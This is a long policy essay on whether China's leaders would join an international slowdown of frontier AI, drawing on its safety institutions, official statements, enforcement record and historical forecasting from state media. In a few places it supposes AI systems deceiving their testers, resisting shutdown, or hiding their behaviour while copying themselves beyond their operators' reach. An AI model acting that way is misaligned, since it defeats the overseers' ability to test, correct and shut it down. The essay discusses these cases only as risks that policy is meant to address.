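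CnAISDA's founding text is also weaker in Chinese. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which suggests defined levels of danger that would trigger a response. The Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems. But both versions say the world should have the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The organization's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

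Singer and colleagues reply that CnAISDA matters because it gives its members more standing at home. They point to the Politburo's study session of April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, whose official summary mentioned "unprecedented" risks. They see this as a sign that the group may be influencing the leadership. The timing is consistent with this, but the summary does not identify where the ideas came from.

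The network's first attempt to influence companies had mixed results. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had signed safety commitments with an industry alliance in December 2024. Companies renewed these under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign again. AI Frontiers also found that no Chinese company that signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

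### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the 2026 conference

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute and CnAISDA member, does much of the technical work that the network doesn't do itself. Its director, Zhou Bowen, promotes the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance equally, as on a graph where the line rises at 45 degrees. Taken literally, the rule would hold back capability whenever safety fell behind, but Zhou has mostly used it to argue for more safety research.

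In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with a report that applied it to Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered dangers including strategic deception and autonomous AI research, and used software from Britain's safety institute. The framework has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable danger, and a developer whose model crosses a red line would have to suspend development, deployment or both. None of the tested models had crossed a red line. Of all the Chinese institutional evidence, this comes closest to an argument for slowing down, because it ties a halt in development to a test result. But the framework binds no other company, and it depends on tests that can detect the danger. At the Hong Kong forum Xue Lan warned that leading developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries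 they had set for it, which would also be a problem for a conditional treaty.

A year later the specialists were more visible. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of the 2025 and 2026 World AI Conferences by the technology analyst Paul Triolo. Triolo now thinks China is spreading AI safety work across several organisations, and that foreign observers were asking the wrong question before the 2026 conference, when they mostly asked where China's AI safety institute was. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the testing tools, while groups at Tsinghua and around Zeng Yi in Beijing decide which risks matter and why. According to Triolo, Chinese specialists have largely stopped debating whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions and are discussing how to divide the work.

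Triolo acknowledges that the lab builds its own models, does commercial work and might have to judge its competitors' products. He found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The lab could tell the government that a model had crossed a red line, but someone else would have to stop the work.

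Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same conference but heard that Chinese developers treat safety as complying with rules, and that loss of control is mostly not among their priorities, though some safety institutions are paying it more attention. Both accounts can be true, since Triolo was describing the specialists and Graylin mainly the companies and people close to the regulators. Graylin's contacts matter more for predicting a slowdown, because regulators would have to impose the limits and companies would have to obey them. Several of his contacts also volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the UN's nuclear agency, which gives some encouragement to people who hope for an agreement.

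### What this view predicts

If China's leaders fear losing control enough to join a slowdown, their warnings should in time lead to binding rules. Regulators would make loss-of-control tests compulsory and give a body such as Shanghai AI Laboratory the right to examine models before release. At some point they would hold back a model because of its dangerous capabilities, even though it had passed every political check. A serious accident at a Chinese lab should speed this up. Singer and colleagues expect that a major incident could quickly shift officials' attention from promoting innovation to managing risk.

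If this view is right, Beijing will object more to the terms of American proposals than to the idea of pacing AI development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) provides some early support. It found that the official criticism in September was overwhelmingly about how Americans had portrayed China. Some influential members of China's AI policy community also told Sheehan and Zhuang privately that they were interested in pacing, though most of the wider community was sceptical. A proposal without new chip controls would be a better test, because this view predicts that Chinese negotiators would respond by discussing thresholds and inspections.

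This view is that China would join a slowdown, not that it would slow alone, so Chinese companies training at full speed while American ones do the same would not disprove it. The clearest evidence against it would be China refusing to discuss a limit that bound both countries equally and that both could verify.

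## The view that the warnings concern political control and influence, not pace

A competing view is that Chinese officials' warnings about losing control are sincere, but refer to the Party's control over people, information and networks, or to China's influence over global rules. Slowing frontier AI development would do little for either.

Lee made the fullest case for this view in September 2026, writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Lee argues that Americans weigh speed against safety, while Chinese officials weigh it against control. In Lee's account, Americans ask how fast frontier models should improve compared with anyone's ability to test and secure them, and worry that the model itself could escape oversight. Chinese officials ask whether the spread of AI will weaken the Party's command of information, data and social order, and much of the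 speed they want is in adoption.

Lee's distinction would explain why Chinese officials talk so much about control and never propose a slower pace. A model can spread rumours or leak a ministry's files once hundreds of millions of people are using it, but not while it is still in training. A government with these priorities would filter models' output, vet products before release and discourage foreign products, but it would gain almost nothing from a cap on training. Lee accepts that loss of control appears in Chinese policy, and claims only that the Party has more immediate worries.

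State media's explanation of Xi's July speech fits this account. Two days after the speech, Xinhua reporters wrote that keeping AI controllable was not meant to put shackles on its development. They mentioned the prospect of machines beginning to "think for themselves", but the dangers they listed were biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data. They also warned, in one general phrase, against letting the technology get out of control and harm people.

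### Chen Yixin's essay

Lee's main exhibit is the essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which appeared in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026. Its title, as Caixin printed it, means roughly "Build a comprehensive security barrier for AI and promote its healthy and orderly development". Chen described six risks, which a Chinese summary of the essay gives in this order:

1. Political security. Hostile forces use fake video, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and wage "cognitive warfare" against China.
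2. Cyberattacks. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in which AI finds software flaws in bulk and fights other AI.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies gather data with AI, while Chinese users process sensitive material with foreign products.
4. Unequal development. Some countries use blacklists, technology controls and closed ecosystems to hold others back.
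5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions can amplify bias and blur responsibility, and the law lags behind.
6. War. Chen cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one.

None of Chen's six items concerns an AI system that escapes its operators. The item on social governance comes closest, but in it Chen asks who is responsible for a machine's decision, not whether anyone could reverse it. Most of the other items involve a foreign adversary, and some are reasons to speed up AI development. Chen wrote that whoever has the algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative in battle, and a minister who believes that is unlikely to recommend waiting. Lee notes that China made "intelligentization" of its armed forces a formal objective in 2019.

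The example Lee picks out is also political. Chen warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest.

Chen's remedies follow from this diagnosis. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen asked for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and a platform to monitor risks and give early warning. He also wanted more research on chips and software and quicker progress on AI laws. Lee adds stronger Party leadership and tighter management of data and online information. None of these measures requires slower development, and the research on chips would help Chinese companies train larger models. Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

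The essay is good evidence of what the Ministry of State Security wants, but weaker evidence of what the leadership as a whole fears. Subversion and espionage are the ministry's job, so its minister would put them first regardless of what officials elsewhere thought about runaway AI. Less than two weeks earlier, the CAC had issued its own list of five main AI risks, reported in China News Service's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Lee cites that report as evidence that the CAC recognises both loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Two of the most powerful bodies on the "control" side therefore described the danger differently in the same month.

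Chen was also not answering the American proposals. His essay came out only a day after Dario Amodei's proposal, and he had almost certainly finished it before the proposal appeared. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported the essay and the foreign ministry's refusal together, which makes them look like a single message. Chen left out a slower pace, but he may not have considered one.

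### What the AI+ targets measure

Supporters of this view also point to China's economic plans. According to Cowhig's summary, the State Council's AI+ plan sets adoption targets of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, and covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Officials who have to meet these targets have an obvious reason to dislike anything that sounds like slowing AI development.

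Local governments have similar incentives. According to Graylin, who visited Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2026, regional leaders answer for jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. The first three are about speed and social stability is about control, much as Lee would predict. Finding out that a local company's model deceives its testers would not help a mayor with any of the four.

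Political control and rapid AI development also conflict less than Lee's contrast suggests. The AI+ plan includes AI for public safety and law enforcement. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) points out that AI helps platforms detect coded language and identify viral posts before they spread. The security services therefore have reasons to want better models, which strengthens the case that they would not press for a slowdown.

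However, the targets are weak evidence about frontier AI because they measure use rather than capability. A phone with a built-in assistant would presumably count towards the 90% even if its model was two years out of date. China could probably meet much of the plan with models it already has, so a cap on training would not necessarily conflict with the plan.

Foreign sales give companies a better reason to resist a cap. Graylin found that text models and general assistants earn little in China, and that growth now comes mainly from demand abroad. Foreign customers can buy American models instead, so a Chinese company that stood still while its rivals improved would risk losing them. This is a reason not to slow alone, but it applies much less to a slowdown that also bound American companies. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to the same collection as Graylin,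 thinks being slightly behind does less harm than this argument suggests. Loke argues that Beijing, by building its strategy around openness, implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive.

### What laboratories and a state think tank put first

Graylin's conversations in July are the closest evidence to direct testimony about priorities. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. They paid comparatively little attention to the use of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers took safety to mean compliance, rarely treated loss of control as a priority, and already found the government's rules burdensome.

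Several people also told Graylin that if Washington cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it test less thoroughly. The argument serves their interests, since Chinese companies want export controls removed more than anything else. It may still be partly true, because thorough testing does use scarce chips.

The companies may be less alarmed partly because they think of advanced AI as a productive worker rather than a rival. Graylin heard them define artificial general intelligence as a system "smart enough to do human work", one long-term goal among several. By November, according to jacquesthibs, Chinese laboratory leaders were talking openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the concept "a very plain idea". In the United States,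 Amodei had just asked for legal limits on the speed of that process.

Lee mentions reports that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results, so a company's silence about these risks doesn't prove that it ignores them. Still, Graylin's account supports Lee's view that a content violation worries developers more than these risks do.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also ranked loss of control against other risks in an AI safety report published on 24 November 2025. According to Concordia AI, CAICT weighed each risk's potential harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind it. CAICT rated the potential harm from loss of control very high, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Data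 leaks from chatbots do less harm but happen often, so they ranked higher, at medium. CAICT gave top priority to grave and likely risks that current systems already pose.

CAICT's testing reflected the same order. It assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT also observed that foreign evaluations tend to test for frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

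The ranking reflects a judgement about timing that may already be out of date. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, and less than three months later it added loss of control to its own safety benchmark. The Hugging Face break-in and the industry reports that TC260 cited in September 2026 came after that. If CAICT applied the same method now, it would have to score both likelihood and maturity higher.

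### Standing abroad

Other observers stress influence. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. Showing concern about safety is nearly a requirement for this, since a government that dismissed the risks could hardly ask to help write the rules. Xiaomeng Lu noticed that safety was newly prominent in Xi's July speech, delivered in front of foreign guests at a conference where China was also presenting a new international organisation.

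That organisation is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke. Graylin reports that it is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, whose founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia but no major Western democracy. Its main work is to help developing countries with training, data and computing power. Ten days earlier, the United Nations had opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the first UN meeting on the subject for all members.

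Graylin sets out two interpretations of WAICO. It may be a competitor that sets standards and makes poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Or it may complement the UN's work, since its programme closely matches a fund that the secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed for skills, data and affordable computing. Graylin thinks China intends WAICO to compete, but that in practice it will complement the UN's work.

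Even if WAICO is a competitive move, it is better evidence that Beijing wants influence than that Beijing uses safety language to get it. In the more than 1,500 submissions to the UN dialogue, according to Graylin, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building capacity. Xi's 5,000 training places were therefore a far better way to win over governments in Africa and Southeast Asia than warnings about losing control of AI. The warnings make more sense as an appeal to Western governments and scientists, but WAICO has attracted few of them.

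A wish for influence would not rule out restraint either. Beijing might well agree to a limit it had helped write, in a body where it had an equal vote, but it would be much less likely to accept the same limit from Washington. Chen expressed both attitudes in his essay, opposing "hegemonism and technological barriers" while promising to work for fair and open international rules.

### The missing opposition

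In the United States, some of the pressure to slow AI comes from campaigners who challenge data centres, unions that contest automation and parents who sue over chatbots. Wang argues that China has no equivalent because the state has dismantled the organisations that might have turned private worry into public pressure. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value because censors remove articles that criticise AI policy. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised state surveillance, the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account.

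Wang notes that people can still complain about scams and lost jobs, especially if they frame the complaint as a call for responsible governance. But nobody outside the state can organise a campaign, so Chinese leaders face no popular demand for a slower pace. In Wang's view, ideological control and regime security are at the core of what Beijing means by "AI safety".

We can infer from this who would decide on a slowdown, but not whether they would choose one. Under the same system, opponents of a cap would have little power to stop it. An American president who wanted to limit training would face courts, lobbyists and Congress, while a Chinese developer would have nowhere to appeal. But the lack of independent voices would make a joint slowdown harder to verify. If a Chinese company secretly broke the limit, Washington could not count on local journalists or campaigners to expose it, and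 would depend more on formal inspection.

### Where wanting control could lead to slowing

There is good evidence for Lee's account of Beijing's priorities, but it gives much weaker support to the inference that a government preoccupied with political control will not slow frontier AI. A government can fear both unrest and runaway AI, and an AI that ignored orders would threaten the Party's control.

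Lee's own formulation leaves room for a slowdown. Lee writes that Chen sees security as "the political condition that allows development and adoption to continue". If so, Beijing would stop allowing the development and adoption of a technology that broke this condition. The disagreement with those who expect China to join a slowdown is then partly about whether officials believe that frontier models can escape control, and how soon. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

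Beijing could lose its confidence that it can shut down a rogue AI. The Straits Times described shutdowns and internet blackouts as Beijing's possible response. These would work if the AI were in a Chinese data centre and its operators knew something was wrong, but not if it hid its behaviour until it had copied itself elsewhere, or if it were an open-weight model running on servers abroad. Losing confidence in these measures would give Beijing a strong reason to slow AI development, which it lacks while it trusts them.

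Some Chinese specialists are already proposing powers for that case. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a law that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict criteria. An expert report for the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures that include suspending risky experiments. Concordia AI, which describes both proposals, also reports that China's legislature isn't treating a comprehensive AI law as urgent and that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not mention AI safety. The experts had presented the idea to the regulator, but there was no sign that political leaders had adopted it.

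China's priorities can also shift for domestic reasons. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe in the danger of climate change after a turning point in the late 2000s, and that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. Chan's evidence is that China is moving away from coal, which it has in abundance and would keep burning if it cared only about energy security. The comparison suggests that beliefs about AI risk could change, but it gives less reason to expect a slowdown, because acting on climate change gave China the world's largest clean-technology industry, whereas a cap on training would give its companies nothing similar to sell.

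Signs of a shift in AI policy are recent and consist mostly of statements. Triolo, who has followed the subject for years, writes that the term *anquan* has usually meant public safety and social stability, and that the July conference suggested this was beginning to change. According to jacquesthibs, the November article in *Qiushi* went beyond social stability and warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations.

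Rebecca Arcesati leaves the question open, doubting that Xi had alignment in mind but allowing that he may worry about unpredictable models.

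## Whether official language has forecast Chinese policy before

Both sides accept that Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI, but they disagree about what will follow. The warnings alone won't settle that, so it is more useful to look at earlier cases where official language was followed by a change in Chinese policy and cases where it wasn't.

### When a statement counts as evidence

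A statement is evidence that a government will slow AI development only if governments that will do so are more likely to make that statement than governments that won't. Even an official's sincere statement is weak evidence if both kinds of government would have made it.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that China will slow frontier AI by limiting training. (The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates.) The analyst thinks a government planning to do so has a 90% chance of warning about loss of control. A government with no such plan has a 70% chance, because it also wants safeguards and a good reputation abroad. In 1,000 such cases, China would slow in 100 and warn in 90 of those. It wouldn't slow in the other 900, but would still warn in 630. China would therefore slow in 90 of the 720 cases with a warning, so a warning raises the analyst's estimate from 10% to 12.5%.

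Now suppose that regulators hold back a finished model from a leading Chinese company because it resisted shutdown in tests. Suppose also that a government that will slow AI development does this with a probability of 0.5, and one that won't does it with a probability of 0.05. The act then occurs in 50 of the 100 cases with a slowdown and 45 of the 900 without one, so the chance of a slowdown rises to 50 in 95, or about 53%. The act raises the chance more than the warning does because the ratio between the two probabilities is 10 for the act and about 1.3 for the warning.

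Much of the dispute is over the 0.7 probability that a government with no intention of slowing AI development would issue such warnings. Someone who put it at 0.3 would raise their estimate of a slowdown from 10% to 25% on hearing the warning, but would still think a slowdown unlikely.

Further warnings add less evidence than their number suggests, because Chinese officials routinely repeat one another's phrases. A minister who quotes Xi adds almost nothing to what Xi said. Counting ten warnings as independent evidence would raise the estimated chance of a slowdown from 10% to about 58%. Silence would have been informative, because under the same assumptions the chance would have dropped below 4% if Beijing had never mentioned loss of control.

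Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice a government wouldn't make unless it was sincere. Delaying a national champion's best model would be a costly signal, while a speech about human control is mostly cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be accurate when the speaker wants the listener to know the truth. For example, a regulator has little reason to mislead companies about what it will soon demand of them.

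### What the *People's Daily* gave away

Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, tested whether the Communist Party's official newspaper, the *People's Daily*, can be used to predict changes in policy. They collected 1,910,989 articles, almost everything the paper printed between May 1946 and March 2019. Its editors put the items they consider most important, including commentary, on the front page, so a change in what appears there suggests a change in the Party's priorities.

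For each quarter, Chan and Zhong trained a neural network on the previous five years of the newspaper to predict whether an article had run on the front page. They then scored it on articles held back from those five years and on articles from the quarter that followed them. The score, called F1, combines the share of the network's front-page predictions that were right with the share of actual front-page articles it identified. Their Policy Change Index is the gap between the two scores. If articles about poverty had always run on the inside pages and then began to fill the front page, the network's predictions would be poor and the index would jump.

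The index rose months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the economic reforms of 1978, a speed-up in reform in 1993 and a slowdown in 2004. Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms. But the index gave no advance notice of the Cultural Revolution in 1966, which Mao began as a covert operation, or of the four-trillion-yuan stimulus of 2008, a response to a sudden crisis. It missed the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and the pause in reform afterwards altogether. On 4 June that year, the newspaper carried one article of barely a hundred words on the suppression.

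The 2004 case is the most useful because the government was slowing something down, though it was market reform rather than a technology. Chan and Zhong read a sample of the articles that the program had misclassified and found that support for farmers and state companies, welfare, and the accountability of officials had all moved to the front page. In October 2005 the leadership launched social policies under the slogan "Socialist Harmonious Society", and privatisation levelled off. The early sign was that other goals had moved ahead of market reform. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, applies a similar standard to Taiwan. It argues that analysts have made too much of officials' statements about unification, and that the best evidence of a coming attack would be signs that Beijing had put unification above its other goals.

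These successes are few, and Chan and Zhong had some help from hindsight. They compiled the list of major events from histories of the period and then compared the index with it. They also acknowledge that one component of the program learned word meanings from the newspaper's full run up to 2017, so even its analysis of text from the 1950s drew on later text. They made at least one forecast in real time, concluding from the index in early 2019 that China was unlikely to make large concessions in its trade talks with the United States. Zhong (2024) reports in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China’s Next Moves* that the talks broke down two weeks later. Chan and Zhong (2020), in *The “Value” of Propaganda*, used the same newspaper to build a second index, which estimates the probability of political crackdowns.

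If Beijing slowed AI development after a serious accident, the decision would resemble the 2008 stimulus, and the newspapers probably wouldn't signal it beforehand. A limit negotiated in secret with Washington might also come without warning. The lack of preparatory language today is therefore some evidence against a planned slowdown, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one.

### Threats that led to war and threats that didn't

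Military threats offer more evidence about wording. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) studies how Beijing has warned its adversaries since 1949. It ranks leaders' warnings by the speaker's office, diplomatic protests from a spokesperson's remark up to a statement by the whole government, and *People's Daily* commentary from the "commentator article" up to the editorial. It also lists stock phrases in rough order of menace. Accusing a country of "playing with fire" is near the bottom. Saying that China's forbearance has limits ranks higher, and saying that nobody should complain later of not having been clearly warned ranks higher still.

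In the border crisis with Vietnam, China escalated both its official statements and its newspaper commentary before attacking, all in under seven months. Local officials in two border provinces protested in late July 1978. A vice foreign minister took up the complaints in August, and the *People's Daily* published its first commentator article on the border on 4 September. In November, days after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union, the foreign ministry warned Hanoi not to mistake restraint for weakness, and the newspaper moved up from a commentator article to an editorial. A second border editorial, published on 25 December as Vietnam invaded Cambodia, contained the phrase about clear warning. Godwin and Miller think Beijing had decided to use force by then. Chinese troops attacked about eight weeks after that editorial, on 17 February 1979.

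Beijing issued the same kind of warnings before it fought in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962 and against the Soviet Union in 1969. It also issued them over American escalation in Vietnam from 1965, and over Taiwan in 1991, 1995, 1999 and 2003–04, but it did not go to war over the island. In 1995 and 1996 it fired missiles into the sea, some of them close to Taiwan's main ports. In 1999, after Taiwan's president described relations with the mainland as "state-to-state", Beijing's warnings were more explicit and came from higher-ranking sources than any since the Cold War. They subsided quickly after 16 September, by which time President Clinton had repeated the American "one-China" policy and a motion to give Taipei a seat at the United Nations had failed.

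A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so these cases don't show that Beijing was bluffing. A 2021 essay from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, explains such signalling through Thomas Schelling's theory of coercion, in which a threat is meant to change what someone else does. Miles Yu, in a commentary for the Hudson Institute, offers a less flattering explanation, reading Beijing's ritual outrage as a symptom of how little it can do. On either explanation, graded warnings show how much Beijing cares about something but are a poor guide to whether it will act. War without warnings would have been surprising, which is close to the pattern in the worked example, where the absence of a statement is more informative than its presence.

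Unlike all of these, warnings about losing control of AI (*shikong*) aren't threats. Vietnam could have ended the warnings of 1978 by changing its behaviour, but no adversary can end warnings about *shikong* that way. Low-level Chinese writers use much of the same vocabulary as the leadership, so Godwin and Miller's advice to pay attention to the authority of the source rather than the theme still applies.

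### From a framework passage to a binding rule

Chinese AI regulation offers cases much closer to the subject. In one, binding rules took effect ten months after an official framework named the risk. TC260's second framework, of 15 September 2025, listed addiction to and dependence on humanlike AI products among the risks it covered. On 27 December the CAC published a draft regulation on such products and took comments until 25 January, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Five agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, as the law firm Latham & Watkins reported, and they took effect on 15 July.

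Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe the draft as acting on the framework's concerns. The draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm, and companies would have needed each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations. Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC to soften or drop the consent rule because nearly all the companies depend on that data.

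The ten-month gap makes the framework's record look somewhat better than it is. China already had strict limits on video games for minors, and its 2023 regulation on generative AI had included a vague instruction to combat addiction, which nobody followed up. The CAC also supervised the framework and then wrote the later regulation, so it may have been announcing work already under way. That wouldn't make the passage a worse forecast, since it still came before the regulation. But Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the second framework, so a risk's inclusion doesn't by itself mean that a binding rule is months away.

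The regulation on recommendation algorithms took much longer. According to Sheehan, the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" was rare in state media until late 2016, when the founder of the news app Toutiao said the app needed no editor-in-chief. In September 2017, the *People's Daily* website attacked such apps in articles on three consecutive days, ending with a call for the government to improve its regulations. In December 2020, the Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a plan for legislation up to 2025. The CAC published a draft in August 2021, and four agencies signed the final rule that December, more than four years after the articles but only about a year after the Central Committee's plan.

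In both cases the regulator was addressing a familiar concern, either what people read online or how screens affect young people. Neither rule limited how capable a model could become. Singer and Sheehan add that for three years the CAC had mostly been making compliance easier to avoid damaging China's competitiveness. A cap on training would go against that trend.

### The loss-of-control warnings on the same checklist

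In the cases where action followed, increasingly senior officials used the same fixed phrases, which appeared repeatedly in channels meant for Chinese readers. In the regulatory cases, a named agency also eventually had a deadline, but Beijing gave Vietnam no date.

The warnings about AI do have a fixed formula, Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control", which has hardly changed since 2023. A formula is most useful as a forecast when people remember what happened the last time officials used it. Analysts in 1978 could look back to Korea and India. No Chinese government has ever limited the training of AI models after using this phrase or any other, so analysts have no precedent to help them interpret it.

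The speakers giving these warnings have become more senior, from an ambassador in 2023 to a vice-premier in 2025 and Xi in 2026. Of the signs listed, this one best supports the view that China will slow development. In the Vietnam crisis, though, the wording became sharper as the speakers' rank rose. On AI, the most specific language has come from a standards committee, and Xi's warning was milder and more general. Since nobody outranks Xi, any further escalation would have to come through sharper wording or a formal Party decision.

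Beijing's warnings partly meet the test of repetition at home. TC260's frameworks, Xi's remarks to the Politburo and the November article in *Qiushi* all reached mainly officials and specialists. None is a *People's Daily* editorial or commentator article, the formats that Godwin and Miller treat as statements on behalf of the Central Committee. There is also little sign of the reordering of priorities that Chan and Zhong's index is designed to detect. TC260's 2026 framework lists preventing loss of control last among its five principles, and innovation still comes first.

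Beijing has issued no instruction to slow AI development. TC260 promises to study guidelines for catastrophic risks but gives no date. The Straits Times reported that Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, which is also only a promise of study. The closest Beijing has come to an instruction is the guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May. Under them, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines came twenty months after TC260 first described loss of control, so the warning has begun to turn into policy, but they don't limit training.

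On this record, Chinese official language has been most reliable as a forecast of the measures it names. Officials who write about loss of control name monitoring, early warning, emergency response and testing, so it would be reasonable to expect binding rules on some of these within a year or two. Their language is weak evidence of whether China is also preparing to limit training, because a government that wanted only the named measures would use the same words.

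A text like the Central Committee's plan of December 2020 would be much stronger evidence. If the Party listed the training of frontier models among the subjects to regulate within a set period, officials would have a specific task, and failure to complete it would be visible. Draft rules on recommendation algorithms came eight months after the plan. But by then the CAC had spent three years establishing itself as the regulator of those algorithms, and none of the agencies that share AI policy has a comparable record on large training runs.

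## What China's enforcement of AI rules shows

Chinese regulators have no record of limiting training runs, but since 2022 they have delayed, altered and removed many AI products. These actions hurt Chinese companies and the ministries that want growth, so they are better evidence of official priorities than speeches.

The enforcement record is limited evidence. China has few binding rules on dangerous capabilities, so an absence of penalties could reflect a gap in the law rather than a lack of concern. Officials can also settle a matter with a company without anyone outside hearing of it.

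The main measures restrain very different things.

| What the state restrains | Measure | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Algorithm filing, from March 2022 | Tell the CAC how its algorithms work |
| Content | Interim Measures on generative AI, from August 2023 | Keep forbidden material out of what the public sees |
| Public release | Security assessment and filing, from August 2023 | Satisfy the CAC before opening a chatbot to everyone |
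| Labelling | Labelling rules, from September 2025 | Mark AI-generated material visibly and in the file's metadata |
| Agents | Guidelines, May 2026 | Get better at catching and stopping improper behaviour |
| Companion chatbots | Rules on humanlike AI, from July 2026 | Guard against dependence and self-harm |
| Foreign access | Draft export controls, October 2026 | Register before sending listed technology abroad |
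| Training | No limit on scale or speed | Nothing |

### How a chatbot gets approved

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A company can therefore train a model of any size and use it in-house without asking the CAC.

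An AI service offered to the public needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice includes any general chatbot. Regulators pay closer attention to products they think have more influence on public opinion, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times report published in The Star.

1. The company tests its model against a standard from TC260, or hires an outside assessor to do it.
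2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for the people who label training data, and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the file. They can question the model themselves through a test account and ask for changes.
4. The national CAC makes its own review. If it is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and gives it a filing number.

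This is formally a filing rather than a licence, but a company cannot lawfully open its chatbot to the public without it. Companies that build a product on someone else's approved model go through a lighter local registration. By the end of 2024 the CAC had listed 302 services.

TC260 published the standard in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions. Some of these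 are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses all political questions.

An assessor also checks at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be free of illegal or harmful material.

TC260 did mention more extreme dangers in the 2024 standard. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass mark for these dangers, so a model could meet every numerical requirement and still be able to deceive its evaluators.

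### The chatbots that waited until 31 August 2023

The clearest delay came at the start. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, and SenseTime and Alibaba showed theirs in April. Invited testers and business customers could use them, but Baidu didn't open Ernie Bot to everyone until 31 August, 24 weeks after presenting it. Several rivals opened their chatbots at about the same time, and Alibaba followed in mid-September.

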